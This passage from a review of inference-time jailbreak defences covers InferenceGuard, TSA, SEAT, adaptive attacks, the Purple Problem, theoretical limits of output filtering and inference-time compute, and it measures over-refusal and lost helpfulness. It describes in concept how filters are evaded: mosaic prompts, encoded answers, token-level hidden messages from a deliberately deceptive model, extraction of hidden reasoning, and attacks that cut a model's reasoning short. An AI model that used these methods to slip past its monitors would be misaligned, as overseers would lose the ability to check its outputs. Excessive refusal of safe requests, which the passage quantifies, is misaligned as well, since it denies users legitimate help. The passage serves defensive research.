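Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later costs less weight. If $\gamma = 1$, the update subtracts each passage's cost from the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, passages that cost 3 and 4 leave 3, so another passage that costs 5 would exceed the budget. The method assigns an infinite task cost to any answer that uses up its budget, so the ordinary search for a low task cost also favours answers that stay within the limit.

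Safety costs can't be negative, so harmless text can't restore the budget. Therefore, adding warnings to dangerous instructions would not make them acceptable, provided the cost model had recognised the danger.

#### What the guarantee covers

By the theorem, an optimal policy for the problem with the added budget state keeps its answers within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability one, if its expected cost is finite. Otherwise, it would exceed the budget with some probability $p > 0$, and its expected cost would be at least $p \times \infty$, which is not finite.

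Ji and colleagues need further assumptions to show that an optimal policy exists and that the system can look for it using the policy model's internal activity:

- The task cost, with a large finite penalty in place of infinity, is bounded, non-negative and free of certain sudden jumps (measurable and lower semi-continuous).
- The probabilities of moving between states satisfy a technical condition called weak continuity.
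- The internal activity contains everything needed to determine the costs and the next state.

None of these assumptions requires the cost model to measure harm correctly. If it assigns zero cost to weapon instructions written in code, they fall within the budget and count as safe under the theorem. A system that refuses every request would also meet the budget, as long as refusals had a low cost. The theorem therefore guarantees only that an ideal policy has a low measured cost, which doesn't ensure that its outputs are safe in practice.

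The working system only approximates that policy. It samples several blocks of tokens, keeps the best few and continues from those. If safety costs are available only for complete answers, a small network called a *critic* predicts whether the answer will stay within the safety budget and how good it will be. If none of the sampled blocks is safe, the system excludes the tokens that failed at each position and samples again. The theory doesn't specify how many samples the system would need.

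#### Results

The experiments used prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and set the budget at 10. On Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training, every answer stayed within the budget. On Alpaca-7B, which had not, 91.04% did, whereas the ideal policy would almost surely stay within the budget. The same cost model guided the search and measured the result, so its errors also affect these figures.

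InferenceGuard also achieved the highest average task reward on Beaver. Most rival methods used a weighted score of helpfulness and harm. None of these kept every answer within the budget, and they were too cautious with answers that were already safe. ARGS, which chooses one token at a time, produced safe answers, but mostly by keeping them very short, and their reward was poor.

Best-of-N and beam search came closest to InferenceGuard's performance when the researchers gave them the same budget rule. Some of InferenceGuard's advantage therefore probably comes from the rule rather than the critic. The reward scores cover only PKU-SafeRLHF's safety-related prompts, so they don't show how the method affects performance in mathematics or programming. The researchers leave jailbreaks to future work.

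### Test-Time Safety Alignment: changing how the model reads the prompt

*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, published in April 2026, describes TSA, a borderline case of output defence that uses the model's output to decide when and how to change its input. A judge scores the model's complete answer. If the score is too high, TSA adjusts the prompt's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, and has the model answer again. The changes are so small that the nearest token to each altered embedding is still the original one.

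The judge is OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service that scores text in 13 categories of harm. TSA uses the highest of these scores. If $X$ is the table of embeddings, $f(X)$ the model's answer and $h$ the moderation score, the quantity to reduce is $\Phi(X) = h(f(X))$. The service returns scores but gives no access to its internals, so TSA can't calculate a gradient in the usual way. It estimates one by adding random changes $U_i$ and observing how the score responds:

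$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

The number $\mu$ sets the size of the random changes. Suppose the original answer scores 0.6, one change raises this to 0.7 and another lowers it to 0.2. The second change has four times as much influence on the gradient estimate as the first, so a step against the gradient moves mainly in the direction of the second change. TSA takes a step of fixed length, generates a new answer and checks its score. It stops when the score falls below 0.1 or after ten rounds.

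With eight random changes per step, each step requires nine answers and nine judge queries, because the current prompt is also tested. If a single step succeeds, checking the result brings the total to ten of each. Ten full rounds would need 90 of each. The paper doesn't compare TSA with best-of-N, so it doesn't show whether estimating a gradient works better than using the same number of queries on more drafts.

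The next table shows how many prompts led to answers that the Moderation API flagged, before and after TSA. The jailbreaks come from the WildJailbreak test set and the direct requests from HarmBench. The steps and times are averages over the jailbreaks.

| Policy model | Flagged, 2,000 jailbreaks | Flagged, 400 direct requests | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 1.2 | 12.1 |
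| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 2.1 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 5.7 | 21.1 |

The same judge guided the search and produced these counts, so the zeros show only that TSA usually reaches its target. The answers were also limited to 128 tokens.

On Llama 3.1, SmoothLLM cut the number of flagged jailbreaks from 218 to 122, and AdaSteer, which alters the model's internal activity, cut it to 85. Neither method had the advantage of optimising the score used in the test. Gemma's weaker result may be due to its smaller embeddings or limited safety training. The paper concludes that TSA amplifies a model's existing safety training and can't fully replace it.

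TSA returns any answer that scores below 0.1 unchanged, which is sensible for ordinary use. The paper also tests 210 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks and finds that the models' average moderation scores don't rise. It cites this as evidence that TSA doesn't favour refusals, but a refusal would usually get a low moderation score too. If a user asked for a crime story and the first draft scored 0.3, TSA could replace the story with a refusal and the test would count this as an improvement. The paper doesn't measure helpfulness directly.

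### SEAT: resisting jailbreaks without refusing safe requests

SEAT addresses over-refusal more directly. In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) aim both to resist jailbreaks and to keep over-refusal low. They argue that a system that judges each token separately will refuse harmless requests because of a single alarming word.

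SEAT runs four branches and uses Saffron-1's reward model to score the likely next tokens in each. It converts these scores into safety probabilities between 0 and 1, then calculates the risk at step $t$:

$$U_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\big(1 - s_t(v)\big)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the policy model's probability for token $v$, and $s_t(v)$ is the token's safety. A dangerous token therefore matters little if the model is unlikely to write it. SEAT then averages the risk over the text so far, with more weight on recent tokens:

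$$R_t = 0.8\,R_{t-1} + 0.2\,U_t$$

If the average risk is 0.1, one token with a risk of 0.9 raises it only to 0.26, while five such tokens in a row raise it to about 0.64. The system converts each branch's average into a safety score, which also depends on how the branch compares with the others. It refuses if all four branches fall below a threshold and otherwise returns the branch with the highest final score.

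The researchers tested the smoothing on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Before smoothing, the harmless prompts had a higher estimated risk than the harmful ones at 37% of steps. Smoothing reduced this share to 10%. Judging partial answers one token at a time is therefore quite unreliable, and combining evidence from several tokens helps.

Tan and colleagues also measured how often four jailbreak methods succeeded, and counted false refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. SCANS is a method for reducing over-refusal by altering the model's internal activity.

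| Policy model and defence | Attack success, range over four attacks | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding | 0–4% | 62% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B, SCANS | 52–74% | 6% | 46% |
| Vicuna-7B, SEAT | 0–6% | 3% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B, SafeDecoding | 0–4% | 82% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, SCANS | 26–42% | 18% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B, SEAT | 2–8% | 10% | 26% |

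SEAT resists attacks almost as well as SafeDecoding, with far fewer false refusals. Llama Guard 3 1B, from which Saffron-1's reward model derives, classified the attacks as successful or not. However, a larger judge, Qwen3-30B, also rated SEAT's answers low for harm.

The false-refusal rates are less certain because they come from matching answers against a list of refusal phrases. The list includes "As an" and "It is not", which also occur in helpful answers, so some of the other methods' very high rates may be overestimates.

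#### How much does the search contribute?

Tan and colleagues also compared SEAT with methods that always return an answer. One of these, Self-Refine, critiques and revises complete drafts, so this is a rare comparison between search and revision. The table gives the range of attack success across the same four attacks, with four branches or the equivalent setting.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B |
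|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 72–92% | 18–26% |
| Saffron-1 | 80–84% | 26% |
| Self-Refine | 70–82% | 14–20% |
| SEAT | 0–2% | 2–8% |

Self-Refine did slightly better than best-of-N and Saffron-1 overall, but these older models are weak at criticising their own answers, and the methods may not have used the same amount of computation. Saffron-1 may also have been at a disadvantage because its reward model was built for Llama 3, whereas Vicuna and Llama 2 use an older vocabulary. Qiu and colleagues warn that the reward model works only with policy models that divide text into tokens the same way it does.

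Most of SEAT's resistance seems to come from its ability to refuse. With only one branch, it blocked every attack on Vicuna. With four branches but no refusal or smoothing, 64–82% of the attacks succeeded. The extra branches mainly reduce false refusals by giving the system more chances to find an acceptable answer. SEAT is therefore closer to a well-calibrated way of blocking attacks than to a method for turning harmful answers into useful ones.

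The results depend heavily on the threshold. On two further test sets, the default of 0.75 let through 5% of attacks and refused 4% of harmless prompts. A threshold of 0.80 let through only 2% of attacks but refused 17% of harmless prompts, while 0.70 let through 16% of attacks and refused 3% of harmless prompts.

A proof also shows that smoothing lowers an upper bound on attack success for a fixed limit on false refusals, but it offers little practical assurance. The threshold in the proof is above 1 when calculated with SEAT's default smoothing, the average risk SEAT measured on harmless prompts, and a 5% limit on false refusals. Risk can't exceed 1, so a system with that threshold would never refuse.

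SEAT adds less delay than most revision methods. On a mixture of 70% ordinary, 20% harmless but suspicious and 10% harmful prompts, the average response took 29.2 seconds with SEAT and 23.3 without it. The ordinary prompts came from Just-Eval, a test of general answer quality, but the researchers used them only to measure response time.

### What each method changes and requires

In the table, neither a moderation score nor a false-refusal rate counts as a measure of nominal performance.

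| Method | What it changes | Access to the policy model | Nominal performance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Which complete draft the user receives | Ability to sample several answers | Yes, but with judges of general quality, not harm |
| Saffron-1 | Which tokens each branch adds | Next-token probabilities and a matching vocabulary | No, only examples of answers to harmful prompts |
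| InferenceGuard | Which blocks of text continue | Control over generation, plus internal activity if it uses the critic | Only task reward on safety-related prompts |
| Test-Time Safety Alignment | The prompt's embeddings | Ability to alter the input embeddings | No, only moderation scores on harmless prompts |
| SEAT | Which tokens each branch adds, and whether to refuse | Next-token probabilities and a compatible reward model | No, only false refusals and response time |

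## Does the protection hold against attackers who adapt to it?

Most of the attack results so far come from fixed sets of prompts. In the tests of *Break the Breakout* and MetaSC, for instance, no attacker could examine the defence and try something else, although real attackers can. A defence that looks strong on a fixed set may do much worse against an *adaptive attack*, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

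### Why a fixed list gives only an upper bound

Let $S(A)$ be the share of outputs that are safe when attack $A$ supplies the prompts. An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so a defence's robustness $R$ is its lowest score over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all attacks that fit the attacker's budget:

$$R = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} S(A)$$

A defence's robustness is its lowest score against any attack, so its score on one attack is only an upper bound. If a defence stops 99% of a public list of jailbreaks, its robustness is at most 99% and could be close to zero. In an adaptive evaluation, evaluators search for attacks that lower this bound. The result is still an upper bound, because they may have missed a better attack, but it is much more informative.

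Evaluators need to attack the whole pipeline, with the policy model, judge, reviser and any fallback refusal running together. Testing the parts separately can make the defence look weaker than it is, because the policy model may never write the text that fools the judge. It can also make the defence look stronger than it is, because a good reviser doesn't help if the judge passes a harmful draft and the reviser never runs. Evaluators should also know how the defence works, since an operator can't count on keeping that secret.

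Tests also need to allow repeated attempts and state how many. Suppose a defence cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 1%, and attempts are independent. For an attacker with 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 93% to 22%. With 250 attempts, it is back to 92%. The attacker now needs about ten times as many attempts, which may be enough protection if the operator suspends accounts after a few dozen flagged requests. These success rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Of the tests described so far, Anthropic's human trial of its first classifiers came closest to this standard, since hundreds of people attacked a complete system.

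### The Purple Problem

A defence can fail because it has the wrong definition of harm, or because it doesn't enforce the definition it has. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) distinguishes these two failures. (This is a different team from the one behind *Break the Breakout*.) Let $\mathcal{D}^*$ be the set of outputs that are actually unsafe and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ the set that the defence treats as unsafe. An attacker can exploit the definition by finding an output that is in $\mathcal{D}^*$ but not in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, or exploit the enforcement by making the system produce an output in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ anyway.

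To study enforcement alone, the researchers chose a definition that can't be wrong: an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital letter. They had GPT-3.5 write 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word, on subjects from fairy tales to sport, and kept 285 of them for testing. The policy models were Llama-IT, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, three open models with 7 billion parameters each. Without a defence, they avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of their answers.

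The attacker knew everything about the system, including the weights. The table gives the share of outputs without "purple", as a range over the three models. An automated search found the suffixes by attacking the fine-tuned models. The last three defences were added to fine-tuning.

| Defence | Ordinary questions | Existing suffixes | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to avoid the word | 100% | 0–3.5% | Not needed |
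| Further fine-tuning on prompts with suffixes | 99–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10–37.5% |
| Showing the model examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Rejecting prompts that look improbable | 100% | 100% | 0–24% |

Three of the five defences look almost perfect in the third column, before the attacks adapt. Once the attacks took the defence into account, the word appeared in more than half the outputs under every defence. The improbability check then rated nearly all the attack prompts as more ordinary than any genuine question, so no threshold could have blocked those prompts without also blocking every genuine question.

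Fine-tuning did make the attacks take more steps. On Llama-IT, the search took about 100 steps against the original model, more than 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after the second round. An attacker limited to few enough steps would have failed.

None of the five defences checks the output. A filter that withholds any finished text containing "purple" would stop every attack in the table, and Kim and colleagues describe output filtering as robust on this problem. It is robust by definition, because the filter checks the same property that makes an output unsafe. Kim and colleagues recommend post-processing as a baseline for other defences, despite the extra time it takes.

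The researchers then applied the idea to a real benchmark, the toxicity part of DecodingTrust, which scores outputs with an online classifier, Perspective API. When they used the same classifier as a filter, measured toxicity fell to zero on all five models tested, from between 32% and 92%, and scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, didn't change. The zero toxicity scores were guaranteed because the same classifier both filtered and scored the outputs. Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and argue that such benchmarks measure enforcement of a definition that nobody has checked. Filtering with the HarmBench classifier, which uses a different definition, rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to the SQuAD questions and lowered its score from 51.7 to 16.8.

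### Why a perfect word filter is not a harm filter

Whether a text contains "purple" depends only on the text, but whether it is harmful depends on what a reader can learn from it or do with it. One of the fine-tuned models, asked what colour red and blue make, answered that mixing them gives a colour intermediate between the two. This answer passes the word filter, but the reader learns much the same thing as if it had said "purple". If the aim had been to keep the reader from finding out the colour, the definition would have failed even though it was enforced perfectly.

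A harm filter must rely on a judge that approximates $\mathcal{D}^*$, and judges make many more mistakes on unfamiliar wording. An adaptive attacker can therefore get past the filter by finding a harmful answer that the judge doesn't classify as harmful, even if the filter blocks everything the judge flags.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask in *LLM Censorship* whether a better judge could close that gap. They distinguish *syntactic* rules, which concern the characters in a text, from *semantic* rules, which concern its meaning, and give three arguments about the limits of filtering.

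By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as acting as a virus. The theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about most programs, or one that rejects any program it can't verify. The second would be safe but would block a lot of useful code.

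Another concerns encoded answers. Suppose a user can ask the model to apply any reversible transformation to its output, and the filter doesn't know which one. Take any permitted text $a$ and any forbidden text $b$, and let the transformation swap them and leave everything else alone:

$$g(a) = b, \qquad g(b) = a$$

A user who knows $g$ and receives $a$ has in effect received $b$. Because the filter can't rule out that a user knows $g$, it has to forbid $a$. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

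The proof is sound, but it sets an extreme standard by requiring the filter to block any text that could conceivably stand for something forbidden. A practical filter only has to judge what is likely, and a plain answer about paracetamol is very unlikely to be a coded recipe for something else. The proof also assumes that the filter reads only the output. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply to systems that consider inputs and outputs together, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier. Such a system could detect an instruction to encode the answer, though it might fail to interpret a complicated one.

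### Harm spread over several answers

The third argument is harder to escape. A harmful text $w$ can often be assembled from parts that are harmless on their own:

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the parts and $S$ is the way they fit together. The pieces of a malicious program, for instance, may each have ordinary uses. If a user obtains them in separate conversations, a filter that checks one answer at a time correctly passes each answer. Glukhov and colleagues call this a *mosaic prompt*.

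Even a system that can return only two different texts could reveal anything, one bit per request, because the two texts can stand for 0 and 1. This assumes that the model follows the attacker's instructions without error and that nothing blocks the requests. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, which a usage limit would make impractical.

Ordinary mosaics need far fewer requests, but the user has to know $S$. Someone who could assemble a weapon from general chemistry answers already knows most of what matters, so the risk is greatest when the model also supplies the structure or when software combines the parts automatically. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat this as a computer security problem. Operators can still restrict what different users and tools may do, monitor users, or limit a system to answers approved in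 advance, though the last option gives up most of what makes a language model useful.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes measuring safety by how much a model's answers help an adversary infer dangerous information, instead of by whether each answer is dangerous. The paper also predicts that proper defences will make models somewhat less useful to ordinary users, because the same knowledge serves both good and bad purposes.

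None of this favours rewriting over blocking. A reviser that receives one harmless part of a mosaic has nothing to repair.

### When filtering is computationally infeasible

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove that for any language model $M$, there is a second model $M'$ and a standard of harm such that the outputs of $M'$ are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of $M$. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

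The proof relies on a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Anyone can find it by starting with $r$ and squaring $t$ times, and there is thought to be no faster way without the primes. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut that needs few steps.

$M'$ picks its tokens using an encrypted message and a puzzle that locks the key, instead of the usual random numbers. Both look random to any filter that can't solve the puzzle, so the text looks like ordinary output. The encrypted message determines how harmful the output is.

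The result assumes that the model is built to deceive, that the harm can't be recognised efficiently, and that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. For this theorem, Ball and colleagues make the puzzle so hard that solving it takes time exponential in the model's running time, so no realistic user could read the message either. The "harmfulness oracle" that solves the puzzle represents the real world, where the consequences of an output may appear only after someone acts on it. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

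The paper notes an exception to its theorem, which is that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. A jailbreaker usually wants an answer that a person can use, and a filter has some chance of interpreting such an answer unless the attacker holds a key that the filter lacks. The theorem is therefore more relevant to checking a powerful, untrusted model than to everyday jailbreaks. It shows that unfilterable models can exist but does not estimate how common they are.

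It also leaves open what rewriting could do. A related theorem shows that filters that modify prompts can fail when a hidden message survives every edit they are allowed to make, but it doesn't cover rewritten outputs. In the construction above, the message lies in the exact choice of tokens, so rewording every answer might destroy the message even if no one detects it. A model could respond by hiding the message in something that survives rewording. The operator would also have to rewrite harmless answers.

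### Does more computation help?

If enough attempts can beat a fixed defence, the defender can respond by using more computation too. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason before they answer. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, and gave the models no special training against the attacks.

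The gains were clearest on tasks with an unambiguous rule. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained hostile instructions. With more reasoning, the attack success rate fell towards zero in many of these settings, although stronger attacks required more reasoning to resist.

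On harmful requests, the models became almost steadily more robust to a fixed suite of 35 jailbreaks, applied to 60 prompts, as they reasoned for longer. But more reasoning made little difference against another language model that learned from its failures and had up to 25 attempts. This attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, a weakness that testing with only the fixed suite would have missed.

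Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to a mismatch between the grader and the models' policies. The attacker often found a version of the request that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules, but the grader still counted the answer as useful for the original purpose. In the Purple Problem's terms, extra computation improved enforcement but couldn't fix an unclear definition.

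The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers looked for 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts found at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
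| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but they succeeded at every level. The middle three levels had only 20 successes each, which is too few to distinguish them by the number of attempts.

Attackers can also target the extra computation. The researchers found an attack that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to mislead. At all but the lowest level of computation, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Operators can at least monitor for unusually short or long reasoning.

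### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated OpenAI's experiments on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, allowing between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When they judged only the final answer, their results were similar to OpenAI's. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of hostile instructions, up from about 35%. More reasoning brought no clear gain on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

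The pattern reversed when they judged the reasoning itself. On hostile instructions, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. Wu and colleagues call this an *inverse scaling law*, and explain it with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens does so is at least

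$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this rises from 1% for 100 tokens to 80% for 16,000. The trend is partly built into the measure, since adding text can't remove an existing harmful passage. It matters more when an attacker wants dangerous instructions, because they can take them from the reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal. An attacker who wants to control the final answer gains little from a harmful passage in the reasoning.

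Hiding the reasoning helps but isn't a complete solution. When the researchers simulated a model that could call outside software while it reasoned, longer reasoning led to more unsafe calls. They also cite a public competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning at least ten times from both o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### The rich get richer

Extra computation helps against some attacks but not others. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (October 2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose that it helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. On their account, a model must process an input well enough to follow its safety instructions before longer reasoning about those instructions can help. Extra computation should therefore help most in models that are already fairly robust.

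The researchers' evidence comes from comparing three related models that read images as well as text. The models had little, moderate and extensive training against altered images. An attacker adjusted an image step by step until the model described a football as a cube, or made a similar mistake. The researchers repeated a defensive instruction up to five times in the prompt as a crude way to add computation.

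| Model's initial robustness | Steps to succeed, no instruction | Instruction given once | Instruction given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| High | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained by far the most, as expected under the hypothesis. But two thirds of its gain came from giving the instruction once, and the further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 8 to 10 steps.

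A second test used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool image models. When asked to reason before answering, the three models classified 13, 19 and 22 more images correctly, from least to most robust. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by the paper's test, but the difference between 13 and 19 images is too small to be strong evidence. A separate result supports the hypothesis more directly. In a model trained to reason at length, longer reasoning gave significant protection only after McDonald and colleagues had made its image-processing component more robust. It is still unclear whether the same holds for text jailbreaks.

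### From reasoning before an answer to revising it afterwards

These studies concern reasoning that comes before an answer, so they are indirect evidence about revision. In both reasoning and revision, though, the model writes extra text and then conditions its answer on that text. The gains in all three studies depended on a rule that the model could apply, and critique and revision also gives the model a rule. It is therefore reasonable to expect extra rounds of revision to help when the rule is clear, such as never revealing a password. There is less reason to expect them to help with harmful requests, where both text studies found little or no benefit from longer reasoning against the harder tests.

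Revision lets the model inspect a complete draft. It can also keep the jailbreak away from the judge, which reasoning inside a single model can't do. The operator sets the number of rounds, so a prompt can't shorten the process as easily as it shortened o1-mini's reasoning. A prompt could still make the gate wrongly skip revision.

The main disadvantage of a revision loop that selects drafts by score is that an attacker can also target the judge, and a longer search has more chances to find the judge's mistakes. Ordinary reasoning involves no such selection, so the improvement that Zaremba and colleagues measured may not extend to TPO or best-of-N. Wu and colleagues leave best-of-N and similar parallel methods to future work.

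Of these findings, the one about exposed reasoning applies most directly to revision systems. Each round produces more drafts and critiques, which may contain what the final answer leaves out. If a service displays them, or lets the model act on them before the final check, an attacker can bypass the defence without defeating the judge or the reviser.

A direct test would run one adaptive attacker, with a fixed budget, against the same revision system while varying the number of revision rounds. A judge that plays no part in the revisions would score everything the attacker could see.

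## How much helpfulness is lost, and how can the loss be limited?

A defence can resist determined attackers and still not be worth using, because most of a service's users aren't attacking it. Those users may get a refusal, a vaguer answer, a wrong answer, or a correct answer that takes longer and costs more. These losses need to be measured separately, because a defence that avoids one can do badly on another.

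### Four losses and how to measure them

| Loss | Example for the paracetamol question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refused safe request | "I can't help with that" | Rise in the share of safe requests refused |
| Vaguer answer | "Too many tablets can be harmful" | Fall in a graded helpfulness score |
| Lower task accuracy | The wrong number of tablets | Fall in accuracy on questions with known answers |
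| Delay and cost | The right answer, 30 seconds later | Extra seconds and tokens per request |

Vaguer answers are the hardest to detect, because they don't look like refusals and may contain no errors. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI graded answers on a four-point scale that would reveal them (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). An answer of no value, such as a bare refusal, scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3, and a full, detailed answer scores 4. To measure how much helpfulness a defence removes, researchers could grade answers to the same prompts with and without it, and compare scores only for prompts that the model answered both times.

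The losses overlap in practice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why black beans should never be president. With one defence, the model refused and mentioned racial discrimination. With another, it wrote about the constitutional right to vote. The grader labelled this second response a partial refusal, although the model may simply have misread the question.

A refused mathematics problem also counts as a wrong answer, so it can appear under two headings. If $R$ is the share of requests refused, $q$ is the average quality of the remaining answers and refusals score zero, then the average quality over all requests is

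$$U = (1 - R)\,q$$

When $U$ falls much more than $R$ rises, the answers themselves have got worse.

### What the defences cost on ordinary tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured refusals, accuracy and running costs for their eleven defences, but not vagueness. They used five benchmarks: XSTest; GSM8K; Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary user requests; IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions; and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as health and law.

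The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Self-examination is the method from *LLM Self Defense*, in which the model checks its own draft. The perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model rates as improbable. Response times are relative to the undefended model.

| Defence | Unsafe prompts accepted | Ordinary requests fully refused | GSM8K | Health | Law | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
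| None | 7.5% | 1.6% | 81% | 53% | 31% | 100 |
| Self-examination | 7.5% | 5.1% | 81% | 52% | 31% | 112 |
| Llama Guard | 6.0% | 2.8% | 81% | 15% | 9% | 99 |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0% | 42.9% | 81% | 53% | 31% | 108 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 1.6% | 55% | 51% | 31% | 602 |
| Self-Defend | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% | 14% | 30% | 108 |

Self-examination had no measurable benefit here. The model accepted as many unsafe prompts as before, but its full refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 4.8% to 19.2% (from 12 prompts to 48). The model may have failed to flag harmful answers that it had just generated itself, and flagged harmless ones because they contained alarming words.

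These counts assume that XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The paper's text swaps these numbers, but its percentages fit only this version. For example, 7.5% of 200 prompts is 15, but 7.5% of 250 would be 18.75.

With Llama Guard, the model accepted three fewer of 200 unsafe prompts and scored the same on GSM8K. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 53% to 15% in health and from 31% to 9% in law. The questions have up to ten options, so the lower scores are close to random guessing. Mistral and Qwen2 showed similar drops. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drops, but some versions of Llama Guard have a category for specialised advice, so it may have flagged medical and legal answers. Or the scoring may have been faulty, since the model with Llama Guard fully refused very few ordinary requests. Either way, the operator of a health service who tested only mathematics would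 have missed the problem.

By contrast, the perplexity filter preserved accuracy on every subject in the table, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it as the default that is often safest for general-purpose assistants. Yet with this filter, the system refused 42.9% of ordinary requests and accepted almost as many unsafe prompts as without it. The rates were similar on the other five models, so the recommendation is hard to reconcile with the results. Exam questions are long and well formed, whereas real users often write short or untidy prompts, to which a language model may assign low probability.

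The loss of helpfulness from the same defence can also vary greatly between models. As described earlier, Self-Defend made Mistral refuse most safe prompts and lose nearly all its accuracy in mathematics. On Llama, it left GSM8K accuracy at 81% but reduced health accuracy from 53% to 14%. An operator therefore can't rely on measurements from another model.

The safety column is seriously limited because XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain requests, not jailbreaks. SmoothLLM is meant to stop finely tuned attacks, so this test measures its drawbacks but not its main benefit. Those drawbacks are still real, since scrambling characters can change the numbers in a mathematics problem, and running several copies of each prompt made responses take six times as long.

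### Why Aligner did worse on plain requests

In a survey published in September 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues tested 16 defences on plain requests and jailbreaks. They ran the defences inside a simple agent, in which a language model can call tools before it answers. In the results below, Qwen3.5-4B selected the tools and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the final answer. GPT-5-mini judged the answers for harm and quality.

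In the original tables, the "attack success rate" on XSTest is the harm rate on 200 plainly harmful requests, with no attack involved. A separate test applied nine jailbreak methods to 50 harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset. "Utility" is the average of scores for relevance, quality and helpfulness on XSTest's 250 safe prompts. All of those prompts sound dangerous, so utility doesn't measure performance on ordinary work such as mathematics or programming. Over-refusal includes partial refusals.

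| Defence | Harm rate, plain requests | Attack success, jailbreaks | Over-refusal | Utility | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 13.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 3.5% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 77.5% | 14.4 |
| Aligner | 23.8% | 4.2% | 16.4% | 44.8% | 93.5 |
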